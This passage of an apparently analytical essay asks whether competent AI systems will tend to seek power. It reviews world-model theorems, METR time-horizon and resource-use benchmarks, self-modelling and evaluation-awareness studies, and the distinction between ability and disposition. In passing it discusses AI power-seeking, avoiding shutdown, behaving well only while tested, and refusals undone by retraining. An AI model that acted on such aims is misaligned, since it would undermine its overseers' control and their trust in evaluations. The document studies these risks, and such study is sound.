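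Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She cannot experiment on them to see what works, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

The proof makes a strong demand, that the agent cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. It also covers only decisions, such as classifying an image, that do not affect the agent's utility by changing the environment. It therefore does not cover an agent that gathers resources now to use later. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such agents, because this restriction mainly simplified the proofs.

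*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; conference title *General agents need world models*) studies agents that act on their environment. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees which state it is in, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. The agent has at least two actions and does not choose between them at random. It can get from any state to any other. This last assumption rules out permanent shutdown, which Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to avoid.

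Somebody gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. Competence then has two parts: the maximum depth n that the agent can handle, and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If n is greater than 1, an observer can use the agent's choices to estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

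|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the observer's estimate of it. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error in P̂ is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and about 0.05 at depth 201. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible at depth 501 must still have the probability right to within 0.1.

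The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the error can be more than six times as large as P. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and still know almost nothing about rare events.

The procedure for recovering the probabilities works like a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often a door opens when a robot pushes it, but we can only watch the robot's choices. We give the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot has to commit to one of these alternatives with its first action, for instance by turning left or right. We then repeat this with different values of r.

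If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, an optimal robot will bet on "more than r" when r is 6, because that bet has a 65 per cent chance of success. When r is 7 the chance is only 38 per cent, so it switches to "at most r". From the switch at seven out of ten, we can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. More pushes give a more precise estimate. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, so we can infer only a range from its choices.

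This argument does not apply to agents with a one-step horizon. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its choices put no useful limit on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. To turn on a light, for example, such an agent needs to know which button is most likely to work, but not whether that button works 90 per cent of the time or 9 per cent.

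They also tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee about them, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which are rarely reliable at everything, though an environment with 20 states is far simpler than an office.

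### What the goals test

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that cannot see which state they are in. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet we learn nothing from its choices.

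The extension works even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals in the proof have no deadline, which is also the best criticism of the original theorem. After placing its bet, the agent can wander at random until it happens to have done everything the goal requires, so it only has to work out which bet is more likely to win. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick. It can certainly fail if the goals are about what the agent observes rather than the real state of the world, since an agent that always sees the same thing can then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

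The goals therefore in effect test knowledge of the environment's probabilities, so it isn't very surprising that an agent must know them to do well. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this dependence explicit with theorems that require agents to do well only on average. Suppose the better side of a bet wins 75 per cent of the time. An agent that wins 10 per cent less often than the best possible agent must be choosing the worse side 15 per cent of the time. An agent that rarely chooses the worse side must be able to distinguish situations that require different bets. For example, if two floors of a building look identical but the exit is on the left on one and on the right on the other, the agent must remember which floor it is on.

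But Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. If a system's tasks involve budgets and colleagues, it has to learn something about money and people, which would also help it gain power. But however competent it is, it need not learn anything about who can switch it off if its tasks never depend on that.

Other work from 2026 suggests that competent agents may know only parts of their world. According to *World Models in Pieces*, no agent can be uniformly reliable at all possible goals in a complex environment, so it makes more sense to test which parts the agent understands. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study robots that move blocks on a table. They distinguish results that a robot can achieve whatever its job, such as picking up a red block with nothing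 on top of it, from results that make sense only for certain jobs, such as stacking that block on a blue one. They prove that agents that can achieve the first kind must have a partial world model. In their experiments, partial models narrowed the search for a plan and earned higher rewards than full ones.

Picking up a block is a shared skill because it helps with both building a tower and clearing the table. The result therefore supports the claim that varied tasks favour such skills, but picking up a block requires only modest knowledge, mostly about blocks.

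An agent can learn something about its environment without training on varied tasks. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for almost any single reward contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. But a full model of such an environment can require 1,900 separate probabilities, so an agent with one narrow goal may contain only a small part of it.

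### Knowledge without aims

The theorems are about what an agent knows, not what it wants. In the main theorem, an agent is a rule that takes a goal from somebody else and returns actions. The proof doesn't give the agent a final goal or specify what it will do when nobody has given it one. An agent could satisfy every assumption and stop as soon as it finishes a task.

Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would pass all the tests, and an observer could recover the probabilities from it, but it would contain no reusable skill. Nobody could build such a table, since the number of goals grows far too quickly with their depth. The reason to expect reuse is still that practice and storage are limited, as in the example of the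 100 tasks.

Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is in principle enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, including objectives the agent never trained on. If harmless tasks teach a system how its environment works, the same knowledge could help it take control of that environment. But the system would still need to have taking control as an objective, and the theorems give no reason to think that training will give it one.

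### One system or many

Even if tasks share many skills, no single system has to possess them all. In Eric Drexler's model of "Comprehensive AI Services", advanced AI consists of many systems that each do a limited job, including developing new services. People get general competence from the whole collection without building a general agent. In the example of the 100 tasks, twenty services, one for each subtask, could do all the work, and reuse would save just as much.

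The world-model theorems cannot rule out that the "agent" is many separate systems, because they depend only on which actions are taken for which goals. Nayebi shows that if tasks fall into separate blocks, a competent agent's memory must keep the distinctions that each block tests. He calls this "informational modularity", but the agent could have either one memory for everything or a separate memory for each block.

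The main difficulty for the services model is that somebody has to divide up the work. A programmer can do this once for a familiar task, but for an unfamiliar one somebody has to work out which services to use and what to do if one fails. Subtasks can also depend on each other. When people plan a wedding, the venue depends on the number of guests, which depends on the budget, which depends partly on the venue. If people coordinate the services, the services may not need general planning skill. But coordinating takes people's time, which gives developers a reason to automate it, and an automatic coordinator would need that skill.

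Drexler's model is therefore a good objection to the claim that every capable AI system must have the full set of shared skills, but a weaker one to the claim that developers will build some systems that have it. Developers already train large language models on text about nearly everything before giving them any particular job.

A single system might also owe its broad competence to a large collection of narrow heuristics. tailcalled accepts this and says that even if intelligence has no simple core, research could still produce general intelligence by "accumulating tons of little tricks". One of tailcalled's examples is a standard image-processing technique that is useful for many tasks because of how light interacts with the world.

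Whether a trick counts as a shared skill depends on how widely it applies. Recognising ladders helps in many Go positions but presumably not with factoring or tax returns. If most of a system's tricks are like this, selection favours skills shared within each field but not across fields, and success at many familiar tasks is weak evidence of how the system will handle a new one. Richens and colleagues accept that people also use quick heuristics and compare new situations with old ones. Their theorem implies, however, that any set of heuristics good enough for all sufficiently deep goals would contain an accurate world model. A set that wasn't good enough could still do very well on short or familiar tasks, so only measurements can show which kind a particular system has.

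## Planning, resource use and self-modelling in competent systems

Researchers have made many such measurements, mostly to find out how useful AI systems are. The measurements cover planning much better than resource use or self-modelling.

Each of these skills comes in degrees. A system needs a minimum level of each to do the varied tasks developers train it on, and it would need much more to gain power. If competence guarantees only the minimum, premise 4 of the competence-based thesis is true but gives little support to premise 5.

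### Planning within a task and beyond it

Planning means working out a series of actions that would achieve a goal, and revising it when something goes wrong. Any task whose steps depend on one another requires planning. Someone moving house, for example, has to book the van before giving back the keys, and has to change the plan if the van breaks down.

At minimum, such tasks require a system to search for steps within an assigned task. Someone else sets the goal, and the planning ends when the system reaches it or runs out of time. To seek power for itself, a system would have to form projects that outlast any particular task, keep working on them while it does other things, and plan around people who would prefer that it stop.

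A system that plans only within its assigned task might still plan to gain a lot of power if that task takes ten years. The distinction between planning within a task and planning beyond it is therefore less reassuring when tasks are long and vague.

At least one language model can plan ahead, although it produces text roughly one word at a time and could simply pick each word to fit the ones before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", and before the model began the second, they found activity that represented the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led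 up to "green". These interventions are convincing because they show that a word selected in advance shaped the rest of the line. However, the model planned only one line ahead, and did so to write a poem it had been asked for.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* roughly estimates how much thinking models can do without writing it down. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) On 43 benchmarks from different domains, models like GPT-5.5 could answer, half the time, questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The benchmarks don't test planning in particular, but the result suggests that for anything much longer, models depend on written reasoning, which people can read.

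### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can complete comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a human expert. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the agent six tries at each task and fits a curve, which we can write as

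P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how sharply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success is 50 per cent when t equals h, and 80 per cent when t is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β were 1, for example, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of one hour.

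There is some reason to treat this as a measure of planning. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps. METR also doesn't count a task as long if it splits easily into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes new faults, and you have to remember what you have already tried to make sense of the later problems.

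Horizons have grown very quickly. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing an 80 per cent horizon of a few seconds in early 2020 and four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. But when METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Once a system completes nearly all of the tasks, its score depends on a few hard ones and on how the analyst fits the curve. For example, correcting a modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but made less difference to earlier ones (METR, 2026).

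ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust, since accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

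A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

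Even perfectly accurate time horizons would cover only the most basic form of planning. METR explains that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act on its own. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's statement that none of its tasks involves interacting with other autonomous agents. A system trying to gain power against people's wishes would have to interact with such agents a great deal.

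### Choosing what to work on

A system that forms its own projects also has to judge which ones are worth starting. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

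The competence-based thesis can explain this weakness. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. If training improves what developers can score, it will improve a system's planning within a task faster than its choice of tasks.

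Results from everyday work inside AI companies are more modest than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that would take four to eight. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still have trouble with experiment planning and research judgement.

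Naam thinks these figures discredit the benchmarks. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time at real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. The horizons he extrapolates from a general index of capability are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of the gap probably arises because METR's professionals come to each task with little or no background. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be a factor of about three or four. That is still large, and Naam is right that messy work is harder than tidy benchmarks, but his case becomes much less dramatic. The researchers who use these agents also assign the tasks, so we can't tell from either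 set of figures whether an agent could form a project of its own.

### Spending a budget and enlarging it

Using resources well means dividing limited resources, such as money, time or computing power, among possible uses to reach a goal. Most practical tasks require some of this skill. At minimum, it means spending a given budget well. For example, a caterer with £600 for a party of forty should not spend £500 on the cake, because that would leave too little for everything else.

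To seek power, a system would have to enlarge its budget beyond what the task requires. A caterer who negotiates a discount on the wine is only making her £600 budget go further. She would be accumulating resources if she took on extra parties so that she could buy the café next door.

Simulated businesses are the most direct tests of this skill. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is simple because the test is meant to isolate the ability to stay coherent over a long period. Performance often deteriorated as runs went on. Some models made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule.

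Those models are old, and researchers have since made harder versions of the test. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several of them. Vending-Bench 2 lasts for a simulated year, and in its "Arena" several agents compete, each with one machine. Other tests involve online shops or a supermarket. Businesses make good tests because a decision about stock or prices affects the seller's cash long afterwards. Most of the tests score an agent mainly by the money its business makes over the whole period.

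Backlund and Petersson say that acquiring capital and managing resources have "dual-use potential", meaning that these abilities could also serve harmful purposes. This seems right, since a model that can run a profitable shop could presumably also raise money for harmful ends.

However, money is the score in these tests. An agent that maximizes its money by the end of the year has done what it was asked to do, and the run ends before it can spend the money on anything else. To find out whether agents gather resources as a *means*, researchers would have to give them another target, such as keeping an office kitchen supplied with coffee for a year, and check whether they built up more money than the coffee required.

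Time horizons don't fill this gap. Witkin quotes METR's admission that none of the tasks in one of its sets, and few in another, "saliently involve making efficient use of a limited resource". METR limits an agent's time and tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), but it checks afterwards whether the agent had enough tokens, to try to prevent the budget from affecting the result. An agent could therefore waste most of its allowance and still have a long horizon.

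Developers have financial reasons to select for agents that get the same result with less computing power. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's agent usage in October 2026 was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. At the 90th percentile, it was worth $23,000 a day.

An agent that hoarded computing power would do badly under pressure to spend less. A company that cared much more about results than costs might instead reward agents for obtaining more computing power, but only as much as the work needed.

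### Knowing oneself and caring about oneself

A system needs self-modelling to decide when to use a tool, check its work or ask for help. One of METR's results suggests how valuable this could be. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent could tell in advance which tasks it would always fail, it could hand them back at once and save the time spent on failed attempts.

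At minimum, self-modelling therefore requires a system to estimate its chances at its current task fairly accurately and to have some idea of what would improve them. A system trying to gain power would also need to know that it is an AI system, who runs it, who can modify it or switch it off, and what those people are likely to do if they notice something odd.

A system need not care about its own continuation, however accurate its self-model is. An actuary can calculate her own life expectancy precisely without becoming any keener to live. A system needs a goal as well as a self-model to care about its survival, whether for its own sake or, like Omohundro's chess robot, only as a means to something else.

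Language models can predict their own success only roughly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models predict whether they would succeed at various tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from the ones they wouldn't. Several became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. When failure carried a penalty, the models made roughly sensible decisions about which tasks to accept, given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. Some models lowered their estimates after failing.

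Reports from OpenAI fit this picture. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. This is weaker evidence, since an agent may hand in flawed work without any view about whether it is right.

Models do better at describing how they tend to behave. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer risky options in economic decisions, using examples that never described this preference. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code likewise reported that their code was insecure.

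Surprisingly, a model can describe a habit of its own that nobody has described to it, but the explanation may be mundane. Training that makes risky options more attractive could also make words like "bold" more likely in general, including in the model's answers about itself. The description would then be accurate without being based on anything we would call a self-model.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested a broader kind of awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were tests. They measured the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

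Recognising a test is useful to a system that wants to behave well only while someone is checking. But it may take more knowledge of tests than of oneself. The study therefore covers one part of self-modelling, and it leaves open whether the models would use what they had noticed. None of these studies measures whether a model cares about continuing to exist. Tests of whether systems resist shutdown have more bearing on that question.

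### Do the skills improve together?

If selection for varied tasks produces general skills, one might expect planning, resource use and self-modelling to improve together as systems become more capable. A single capability score can hide whether they do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable's 167. The differences between these two very capable systems are fairly small, but they show that the system with the higher overall score need not be better at everything.

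The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is probably more important. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Agents' success at OpenAI also varies greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded without help at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. OpenAI sorted the tasks by type of work and not by the skills they require, so these figures don't show why the agents did worse at launching runs. Whoever launches a run has to choose the settings in advance and commit expensive computing power, so the agents may have failed at planning and budgeting, but they may also have failed for a more mundane reason, such as unfamiliar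 software.

Different measures of the same skill can also improve at different speeds. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's horizons, which would make them eight times as long after a year if the trend held. The horizon for models that write down no reasoning takes about a year to double. Much of the recent progress on long tasks therefore seems to come from better use of written reasoning and tools, and less from what a model can work out silently.

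Self-modelling provides the clearest evidence that the skills don't always improve together. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would succeed at, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. The simulated businesses used to test resource use require budgeting, planning and memory, so a higher profit doesn't show which of these has improved. Testing whether planning, resource use and self-modelling improve together would require separate scores for each from the same systems.

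Uneven progress doesn't refute premise 4, because the premise is about skills that varied tasks reward, and developers may not be rewarding all three equally. Suppose a system earns a point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying it doesn't know. Guessing then scores at least as well as admitting ignorance, so training never favours the admission. If developers took away a point for each wrong answer, the system would do best by answering only when its chance of being right was above one half, and it would need to judge that chance well.

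## Whether a skill is a disposition to use it

A system may be able to say "I don't know" but always guess, because admitting ignorance never earned it any points. Premise 5 of the competence-based thesis says that a system with the shared skills tends to seek power, and whether this is true depends on how common such gaps between skill and behaviour are. If having a skill largely consists in being disposed to use it, premises 1 to 4 provide most of the support for premise 5. Otherwise, all four could be true of a system that never seeks power.

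Suppose the locksmith can open any door in town but opens only the very few that clients hire her to open. She has no tendency to use her skill on the rest.

### Being able to open a door

On the simplest philosophical account of ability, which goes back to G. E. Moore, a person can do whatever she would succeed in doing if she tried. A locksmith can open her neighbour's door because she would succeed if she tried.

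This account must allow for bad luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and missed, so it is false that she would have made the putt if she had tried, but she still has the ability. One remedy, from the philosopher Romy Jaster, is to say that someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. What counts as high enough varies. Vetter and Jaster (2017) point out in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that Usain Bolt is able to run 100 metres in under 9.58 seconds even though he nearly always fails when he tries. Similarly, an AI system that could break into a bank's computers on one attempt in fifty would count as able to do it.

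The encyclopedia also distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to do it now. An AI system that could run an online shop but has no internet connection is in the same position. Premise 4 is about general abilities.

All these versions of the account describe what happens when someone tries. A disposition to open doors would mean that, over some range of circumstances, she *does* try. If we ignore accidental successes, we can write the relation between the two as

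P(does X) = P(tries X) × P(succeeds at X, given that she tries).

Suppose the locksmith passes 1,000 locked doors in a month, and clients hire her to open five of them. She tries only those five and opens them all. A burglar passes the same doors, tries half of them and opens one in ten of those he tries. The burglar is a tenth as skilled but opens 50 doors, ten times as many as she does.

Premises 1 to 4 are about the second factor, skill, and premise 5 requires the first, the tendency to use it, to be more than negligible. But the two factors multiply, so skill makes any existing tendency more serious. If the burglar became as good as the locksmith, he would open 500 doors.

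### Are abilities dispositions?

Some philosophers, including Michael Fara, hold that abilities are a kind of disposition, which seems to support premise 5. Barbara Vetter quotes Fara's definition in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*: an agent has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if and only if she has the disposition to do it when, in those circumstances, she tries.

Fara's view explains well why people keep an ability when bad luck makes them fail. A glass packed in bubble wrap is still fragile, although it would not break if struck. Similarly, the locksmith is still able to open a door when a passing lorry jolts her hand.

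But the disposition in Fara's definition is a disposition to succeed *when she tries*. We can't infer from it how often she will try, just as we can't infer from a glass's fragility how often people will knock it off the table. Another version of the view, which Vetter finds in Gilbert Ryle and Ernest Sosa, leaves out trying and defines an ability as a disposition to do something well if one does it at all. This doesn't support premise 5 either, because the locksmith could be disposed to open doors well and still rarely open them.

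The argument that abilities are dispositions, and that a system able to gain power is therefore disposed to gain it, uses "disposition" in two senses. Vetter observes that she may be able to steal something without being disposed to, since she is not a kleptomaniac. Vetter and Jaster add that a person can have an ability without the matching disposition, or the disposition without the ability. Someone may be able to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet without tending to do it, while many people are disposed to miss their first deadlines, which nobody would call an ability. An AI system could likewise keep trying to gain power with no chance of succeeding.

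Vetter rejects both versions of the dispositional view, partly because people often use their abilities without trying to. This reason gives premise 5 some support. A cyclist, for example, makes dozens of small movements to keep her balance without deciding on any of them. Vetter also cites David Löwenstein's example of someone who resolves not to read the advertisements along a street but reads them anyway, because she can't help understanding the words.

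Some of the skills in premise 4 may work like this. Perhaps the locksmith can't walk down a street without noticing which locks are cheap. A system that knows a lot about budgets might notice, while booking a flight, that its account has no spending limit. But noticing an opportunity is different from taking it. Gaining power usually requires a long series of actions, and it would be surprising if a system carried them all out as automatically as a reader takes in a billboard.

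A single step could become automatic. For instance, a system might ask for extra computing time at the start of every large job, as a cyclist leans into a bend without thinking. But the habit would operate only during those jobs, just as the cyclist balances only while riding.

### What counts as trying in a machine

It isn't obvious that a language model tries to do anything, but to measure skills, we can say that it tries to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. We can check this by changing the input. Suppose a system transfers £200 out of a client's account. If it was trying to pay her electricity bill, it should transfer a different amount when the bill is different, and the same amount when she words her request differently. If it transfers £200 whatever the size of the bill, it was doing something else.

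To measure an ability, a researcher would work out how often the system succeeds when it tries, ignoring occasions when it was doing something else. This is a good way to measure ability, but it leaves out how often the system tries, which is the evidence we need for premise 5.

Chatbots also illustrate the distinction. After developers train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, such as requests for hate speech, it complies much less often. Yet an unusual prompt or a little more training can often bring the behaviour back, which suggests that the first round of training left the skill mostly intact and reduced the tendency to use it.

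If the refusals were perfect, so that no prompt could get round them, the case would resemble one that philosophers have discussed, in which a man's phobia prevents him from even trying to touch a spider. If he tried, he would touch it, because he would try only if he were free of the phobia. Moore's account therefore implies that he can touch the spider, which Vetter and Jaster think is wrong. Fara answers that a thing has no disposition to behave in a certain way in circumstances it cannot be in. In his example, a rubber ball nailed to a wall is no more disposed to bounce than to melt when dropped. But Randolph Clarke objected that the nail doesn't seem to make the rubber any less bouncy.

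A ball nailed in place is a useful comparison for an AI system that refuses to use a skill, because the nail can be removed. If someone could undo the system's refusals with an afternoon of retraining, it would be unwise to treat the skill as gone, however we define "ability". It would be equally unwise to infer that the system is disposed to use the skill, since the refusals would have reduced that tendency to nothing.

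### Knowing when to use a skill

So there can in principle be a gap between having a skill and using it, but defenders of premise 5 can still argue that the gap is small in the systems people train. One argument is that competence includes recognising when a skill would be useful. A locksmith who knew everything about locks but never thought of using her picks when a client had lost his keys would not be a competent locksmith.

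Work on the nature of skill supports this. The encyclopedia quotes Ellen Fridland, who holds that skilled agents can adapt their intentions in ways that are "appropriate, effective, and flexible given their overall goals". Mayr and Vetter argue in *Adaptive abilities* that abilities differ from mere tendencies in that agents exercise them adaptively. A system that used a skill only when someone named it would therefore have a lesser version of the skill.

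But a locksmith could use her picks "unprompted" in two senses. She could choose them when a client says only "get me into my house", or she could go out at night and open houses without a client. Competence doesn't require the second, but it does require the first, because clients want results and rarely know which tools will produce them.

Fridland's words "given their overall goals" matter for the same reason. If the locksmith wants to run an honest business, leaving her neighbour's door alone is itself a skilled choice. She may see that burglary would pay off her mortgage, but seeing that something would serve a goal moves an agent only if she has that goal and nothing outweighs it.

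Skill can still affect what an agent tries to do. Suppose someone attempts a task only when p × V is greater than c, where p is her chance of success, V is how much she values succeeding, and c is the value to her of what she gives up by trying. If V is 100 and c is 30, she won't try when p is 0.2, because p × V is only 20. When p rises to 0.9, p × V is 90, so she tries. Greater skill can therefore bring out a tendency that less capable systems never showed, which is a good reason not to rely too much on their record. But if V is zero, she won't try however skilled she is. Premises 1 to 4 imply a higher p but don't specify V.

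### No separate faculty of trying

Another argument starts from how AI systems work. A trained system is in effect a single mapping, or "policy", from situations to actions (or to probabilities of actions). It needn't contain one part that has skills and another that decides whether to use them. On this view, the distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do is carried over from the way we talk about people, and a skill is just a pattern in what the system does.

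The conclusion doesn't follow, although the description of the policy is fair. Claims about ability and claims about tendency are about different entries in the mapping. Suppose the locksmith faces twenty doors and clients have hired her to open ten of them. She might open or leave each of the other ten, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies on which she opens all of her clients' doors. On one of these policies she leaves the other ten shut, and on another she opens all twenty. Her performance for clients is the same on all 1,024.

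A better version of the argument appeals to how systems generalise. Training that improves a system's behaviour in one situation also changes what it does in similar ones, so a system that learns to open doors on request could well start to open some without a request. Whether it does depends on which situations the system treats as similar. We have to learn that by observing the system, since it doesn't follow from the fact that there is only one mapping from situations to behaviour.

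Researchers have begun to measure tendencies separately from skills. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tests AI systems for a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. It finds that systems with similar capabilities can differ in these tendencies, and that the differences predictably affect how well they do at tasks. If skills determined tendencies, similarly capable systems would not differ in this way.

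Differences in tendency can also distort measurements of skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate people. It may fail at a persuasion task, but this would not show that it lacked the capability to persuade.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) covers more of these tendencies, or "propensities". A researcher can use a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) to move the model along a scale from −3 to +3 for a given propensity. Each task has a lower and an upper limit on the scale, and the researcher estimates the model's propensity by scoring its responses against those limits. If instructions can move a model along the scale, the same policy can produce quite different tendencies depending on what the model has been told.

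None of the four original propensities is a tendency to seek power, so these results don't show how often capable systems have that tendency. But they are evidence against the general claim that a skill and the tendency to use it are the same thing.

### What selection acts on

The most promising argument for a small gap between skill and disposition is about selection. Training can reward a system only for what it does, so a system that has become good at gathering resources presumably got there by gathering them and being rewarded for it. The same process should also have given it a tendency to use the skill.

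This seems right, but the tendency may be narrow. Suppose the apprentice works eight hours a day and each door takes 20 minutes, so she can open 24 doors a day, and only clients pay. If there are plenty of clients and she opens a stranger's door for every client's door, she earns half as much as she could, so selection would favour apprentices who leave strangers' doors alone.

With only six clients a day, she would have six hours to spare and could open 18 strangers' doors without losing any income. Selection by income would then neither favour nor penalise doing so. And if every locked door she came across during her apprenticeship belonged to a client, her record would be the same whether she had learned "open doors for clients" or "open locked doors".

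Training on tasks has the same limitation. Every situation in it comes with a task, so it doesn't test what the system would do without one. Nayebi's point that a competent agent need not make distinctions its goals never test also applies, because such a system need not have learned to distinguish having a task from not having one. The argument from selection therefore leaves open both the reassuring and the worrying possibility.

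A system can also have skills it never practised directly. In the earlier example of 100 training tasks, a system with 20 shared skills could attempt thousands of combinations that never came up in training, and selection would never have acted directly on that ability. A method of gaining power could be one of these combinations. The more generally a system's skills apply, the more it can do that it was never rewarded for, so in this respect general competence widens the gap between ability and selected behaviour.

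### One job at a time, or between jobs

All three arguments support a *task-bound* tendency, in which the system uses a skill whenever its current task calls for it and stops when the task ends. The sense of premise 5 that people worry about requires a *persistent* tendency, which continues from one task to the next or appears when there is no task.

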